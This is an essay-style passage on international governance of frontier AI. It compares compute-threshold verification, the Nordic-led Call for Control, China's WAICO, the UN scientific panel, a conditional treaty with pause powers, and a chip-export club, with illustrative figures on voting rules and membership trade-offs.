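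This works only if the country has declared all its chips and nobody can falsify the records. No rival governments seem to have tried such a scheme. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. That is plausible for a large training run in a declared data centre, but much less so for what happens afterwards, because weights are easy to copy. Stealing plutonium reduces the stock, but a developer whose weights have been stolen still has all of them.

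A computation threshold also goes out of date, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes very little. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance was falling by about two-thirds a year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and the 10,000 chips could train it in a month. Inspectors would have to watch many more data centres, or lower the threshold and deal with many more developers.

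Even a perfect count of operations would not show whether a model was safe. Inspectors would have to test the model to find that out, and officials from a rival country would then learn a good deal about how it worked.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text is short and makes three requests:

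1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that can set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

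The list had 22 names at the launch, from 20 countries and the European Commission, and other leaders can still sign. Besides the Nordic and Baltic signatories, it included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and Spain, and the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France were missing, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out.

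The Call is not binding and sets no thresholds. Its first request is to companies, but testing becomes mandatory only if a government passes a law. The signatories did not promise to pass such laws, though they could have.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the atomic agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison fits the text reasonably well, because the leaders asked for standards and verification but not licences. However, the word "enable" is cautious, since an institution could enable verification by publishing methods, without sending inspectors.

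The Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch objected that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the US government could already act against the leading companies under European law and computer crime laws. He is probably right that prosecutions would work faster than a treaty, at least against companies with assets in Europe or America.

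### The organisation in Shanghai

China already has a treaty for an international AI body. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO's purpose as promoting cooperation and keeping the development of AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The founders included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos.

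Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 12 August, China's foreign minister put the total at 38. None of these countries belongs to the G7 or the EU.

*Интеллектуальное большинство*, a column by the political scientist Anna Sytnik (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes the organisation's terms. Each member has one vote on the council, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. The organisation deals only with civilian AI. It has a secretariat but no permanent, independent scientific body, and members settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration.

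WAICO has only one of the four powers, and in a modest form. RCC, a communications organisation of former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems compatible and supporting open-source development. A member will presumably owe its annual contribution, but nothing in these terms would let WAICO inspect Moonshot or stop it from publishing a model. China is the only member with leading frontier developers, so a WAICO standard on publishing weights could reduce imported risk in every country, but the organisation's support for open source makes a strict standard unlikely.

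The agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and Vesti, a Russian state broadcaster, reported Russia's acceptance on 18 November, so one more country would bring it into force. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, noticed that with three members, two could hold a meeting, and a single vote could carry a decision if the other member abstained. With all 38 members, a meeting would need 26, and 18 votes would be enough to carry a decision.

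Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both this agreement and the Call, judging by the founders named in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*. They evidently don't think they have to choose, but the US government may disagree. Sytnik reports that it has drafted a warning to members of Pax Silica, its coalition on supply chains for chips and AI, that they could be excluded if they also join the rival Chinese system, as Kazakhstan has done.

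### The UN panel and dialogue

The only international body on AI that includes nearly every country deals with the science. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set the terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members summarise existing research each year without telling governments what to do. Governments and others discuss that research at the dialogue, which meets annually. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can make binding rules, and neither covers military AI.

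The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first dialogue in Geneva, and its first full assessment is due in 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*. The panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm.

A report like this could matter legally as well as politically, because governments in the General Assembly would struggle to claim they hadn't seen the evidence. But an annual report is slow for a field in which open models catch up with closed ones in three to eight months. The panel seems aware of this, since it published a shorter brief on 21 September.

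The panel also has to be both credible to scientists and acceptable to governments. Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a group of 134 developing countries, warned in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that institutions like it lose authority when they fail to balance the two. A licensing authority would have less reason to trust findings that governments could edit, but governments might ignore a panel they had no part in.

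### A treaty with the power to pause

A much stronger design appears in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which reviews earlier proposals and recommends a "conditional" treaty. Suppose its threshold were 10²⁶ operations and a company in Toronto planned a larger run. The treaty would require three kinds of audit:

- an audit of the model, to see what it can do and whether it is dangerous
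- an audit of information security, to see whether somebody could steal the weights
- an audit of governance, to see whether the company's managers follow their own safety procedures

An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits. If it judged the risk unacceptable, it could pause development.

The pause is close to a refused licence, so this design includes at least three of the four powers. It would reduce imported risk wherever the treaty applied, including risk from open-weight models, because the institutes could act before anyone published the weights. It would also reduce exported risk if institutes from several countries made the decision. The security audit is particularly useful because a stolen model is outside everybody's control.

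The existing network of institutes, which China has not joined, has no power to stop a company from doing anything. Governments would have to give it that power and then make their own companies obey it.

The institutes would also need a voting rule. Suppose ten institutes judge independently, and each has a 10 percent chance of objecting to a harmless training run and a 60 percent chance of objecting to a dangerous one.

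| Objections needed for a pause | Chance of pausing a harmless run | Chance of pausing a dangerous run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 7% | 99% |
| 6 | About 0.01% | 63% |

A rule that lets one objection stop a training run would stop most harmless runs. A majority rule would miss more than a third of the dangerous runs. Requiring three objections works much better than either, at least on these invented figures. Real institutes share methods and would make some of the same mistakes, so the three-objection rule would do less well in practice. Institutes also work for governments, so an American institute might be unable to object to an American model.

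### One body or several

Cihon, Maas and Kemp asked in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) whether the world needs one organisation for AI or can manage with many. They thought a central body would have more political authority and avoid duplicated work. It may also help poor countries take part, because a small foreign ministry can't send someone to many separate forums.

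For open-weight models, a single international body could also reduce the chance of a wrongful approval somewhere. If one equally reliable body that developers could not bypass replaced the ten independent authorities in the earlier example, that chance would fall from 40 percent to 5 percent.

However, Cihon and colleagues warned that central institutions can be slow and brittle. Trade talks show how slow they can be. In 1947, 23 countries took about seven months to agree on a first set of tariff cuts. The Uruguay Round, with 123 participants, took seven and a half years. At that speed, AI models would fall out of use years before governments finished negotiating about them.

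Careful drafting can allow some of a treaty's rules to change without a new treaty. ICAO's council can change technical standards for aviation by a two-thirds vote, and a government that departs from them must tell the others. An AI treaty could likewise set the procedure in its main text and leave the computation threshold to an annex that experts revise every year.

The risk that a single international body will stop working is harder to design away. The World Trade Organization lost its working appeals body in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges, and countries that had relied on it had no equivalent. If a single AI body failed in the same way, national authorities that had closed their own testing units would be worse off than before the body existed.

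Companies would also have more to gain from capturing a single body. A company that wanted to publish a risky model would need to persuade only one set of officials, and most of the people qualified to judge the model would have worked for such companies or hope to. Companies could also use money to gain influence. Sytnik notes that WAICO may accept donations from companies and individuals, with no limit on one donor's share and no compulsory public register of gifts.

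Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body covering related issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. Klein and Patrick prefer several linked institutions. Dividing the work according to the four powers is reasonable. A global panel can assess the science at little risk, since governments can ignore it if it goes wrong. Inspection needs a body with a narrow task and members that accept it. A badly designed body would do the most damage if it had the power to issue licences, and a national authority can license most hosted models.

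### Who has to be a member

Cihon and colleagues also describe a trade-off between breadth and depth, because fewer countries join an agreement that demands more. For AI, the United States and China matter much more than other countries. The UN panel found that US and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, as dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* reported.

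Suppose models from countries other than the United States and China cause 10 percent of the world's exposure to harm from AI. If those countries formed a strict licensing body for their own developers and removed 80 percent of the harm from their models, total exposure would fall by 8 percent. A body that also included the United States and China might agree only on weak rules that removed 15 percent of the harm from each model, but total exposure would then fall by 15 percent, nearly twice as much.

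The strict group would reduce harm more if it also licensed foreign models sold to its residents. If this brought 40 percent of exposure under its control, harm would at first fall by 32 percent. But if half of that harm came back through open-weight models, the reduction would be 16 percent, about the same as for the weak body. These inputs are guesses, and the ranking depends on them, but they suggest that membership alone is a poor measure of a body's value.

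The US government has refused to join any international body for AI oversight. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He preferred to rely on the independence and sovereignty of nations. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the members of the UN's AI panel, although the panel can only write reports. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay casting the other vote against.

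This objection is partly sound. The United States would give up more than anyone else under an international licence, because it has the most models to submit, and countries with no developers could outvote it without losing anything themselves. Inspectors might also carry secrets to Chinese competitors. The objection is much weaker against the body's other powers, because an American regulator that reads a scientific report or adopts a testing standard loses no authority over American companies.

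The United States has also accepted intrusive inspection when it got the same in return. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet and later Russian inspectors spent 13 years stationed outside a rocket-motor plant in Utah, while Americans did the same at a missile factory in Votkinsk. The two governments ran the inspections without an international body. Their new channel for AI incidents might grow into something similar, though it is far from that now.

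China says it wants global governance, but within the United Nations. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which Chinese researchers wrote with foreign contributors, calls for a UN-centred system and criticises countries that seek strategic advantage through export controls and "technological blockades". Beijing could see a body that counted chips as a better way of enforcing American controls. Its inspectors would also learn how many chips China had and where they were.

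One way to win China's cooperation is to let it buy advanced chips in return for accepting inspectors. A registry would then no longer serve only to keep chips away from China. The US government would have to agree to the sales, but its newest rules go in the opposite direction.

### Starting with a club

A smaller group could start without waiting for either country. Under the Chips for Peace proposal, published by Lawfare, members would commit to regulating their own frontier developers, sharing the benefits of safe AI widely, and stopping non-members from undercutting them, partly by controlling exports of chips and cloud computing. Control of the chip supply would support the agreement much as control of highly enriched uranium supports nuclear agreements.

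This proposal assumes that the United States leads the club. Without the United States, the signatories of the Call would still have some influence over chips, since ASML is Dutch and buys essential optics from Germany. But cutting off ASML's customers would hurt the world economy, and the United States would retaliate. Even a complete stop would leave existing chips running for years. The club could more believably threaten to deny access to its own markets. The EU, Canada, Australia and Singapore could all refuse the same hosted model, which would cost its developer far more than a refusal by one of them.

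A club like this would probably reduce imported risk more than exported risk. Its members could keep out a hosted model that endangered their residents, but an American authority would still have little reason to protect Kenyans unless Kenya belonged to the club and the other members acted on its behalf. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the UN dialogue, said in UN News' *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* that developing countries worry about being left behind permanently. They might see a club of rich importers as one more way to keep AI from them.

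The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, had a similar problem. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed it in September 1987, and its members restricted trade in the harmful chemicals with countries that stayed out. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the richer members had agreed to a fund to help poorer ones comply. Every country in the world has since joined.

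The ban was much easier to accept because the chemical companies could sell substitutes. Frontier models have no obvious substitute, so an AI club would have to offer outsiders something else of value. Kenya might accept cheap access to licensed hosted models and help with hospital security, while China would probably want the chips.
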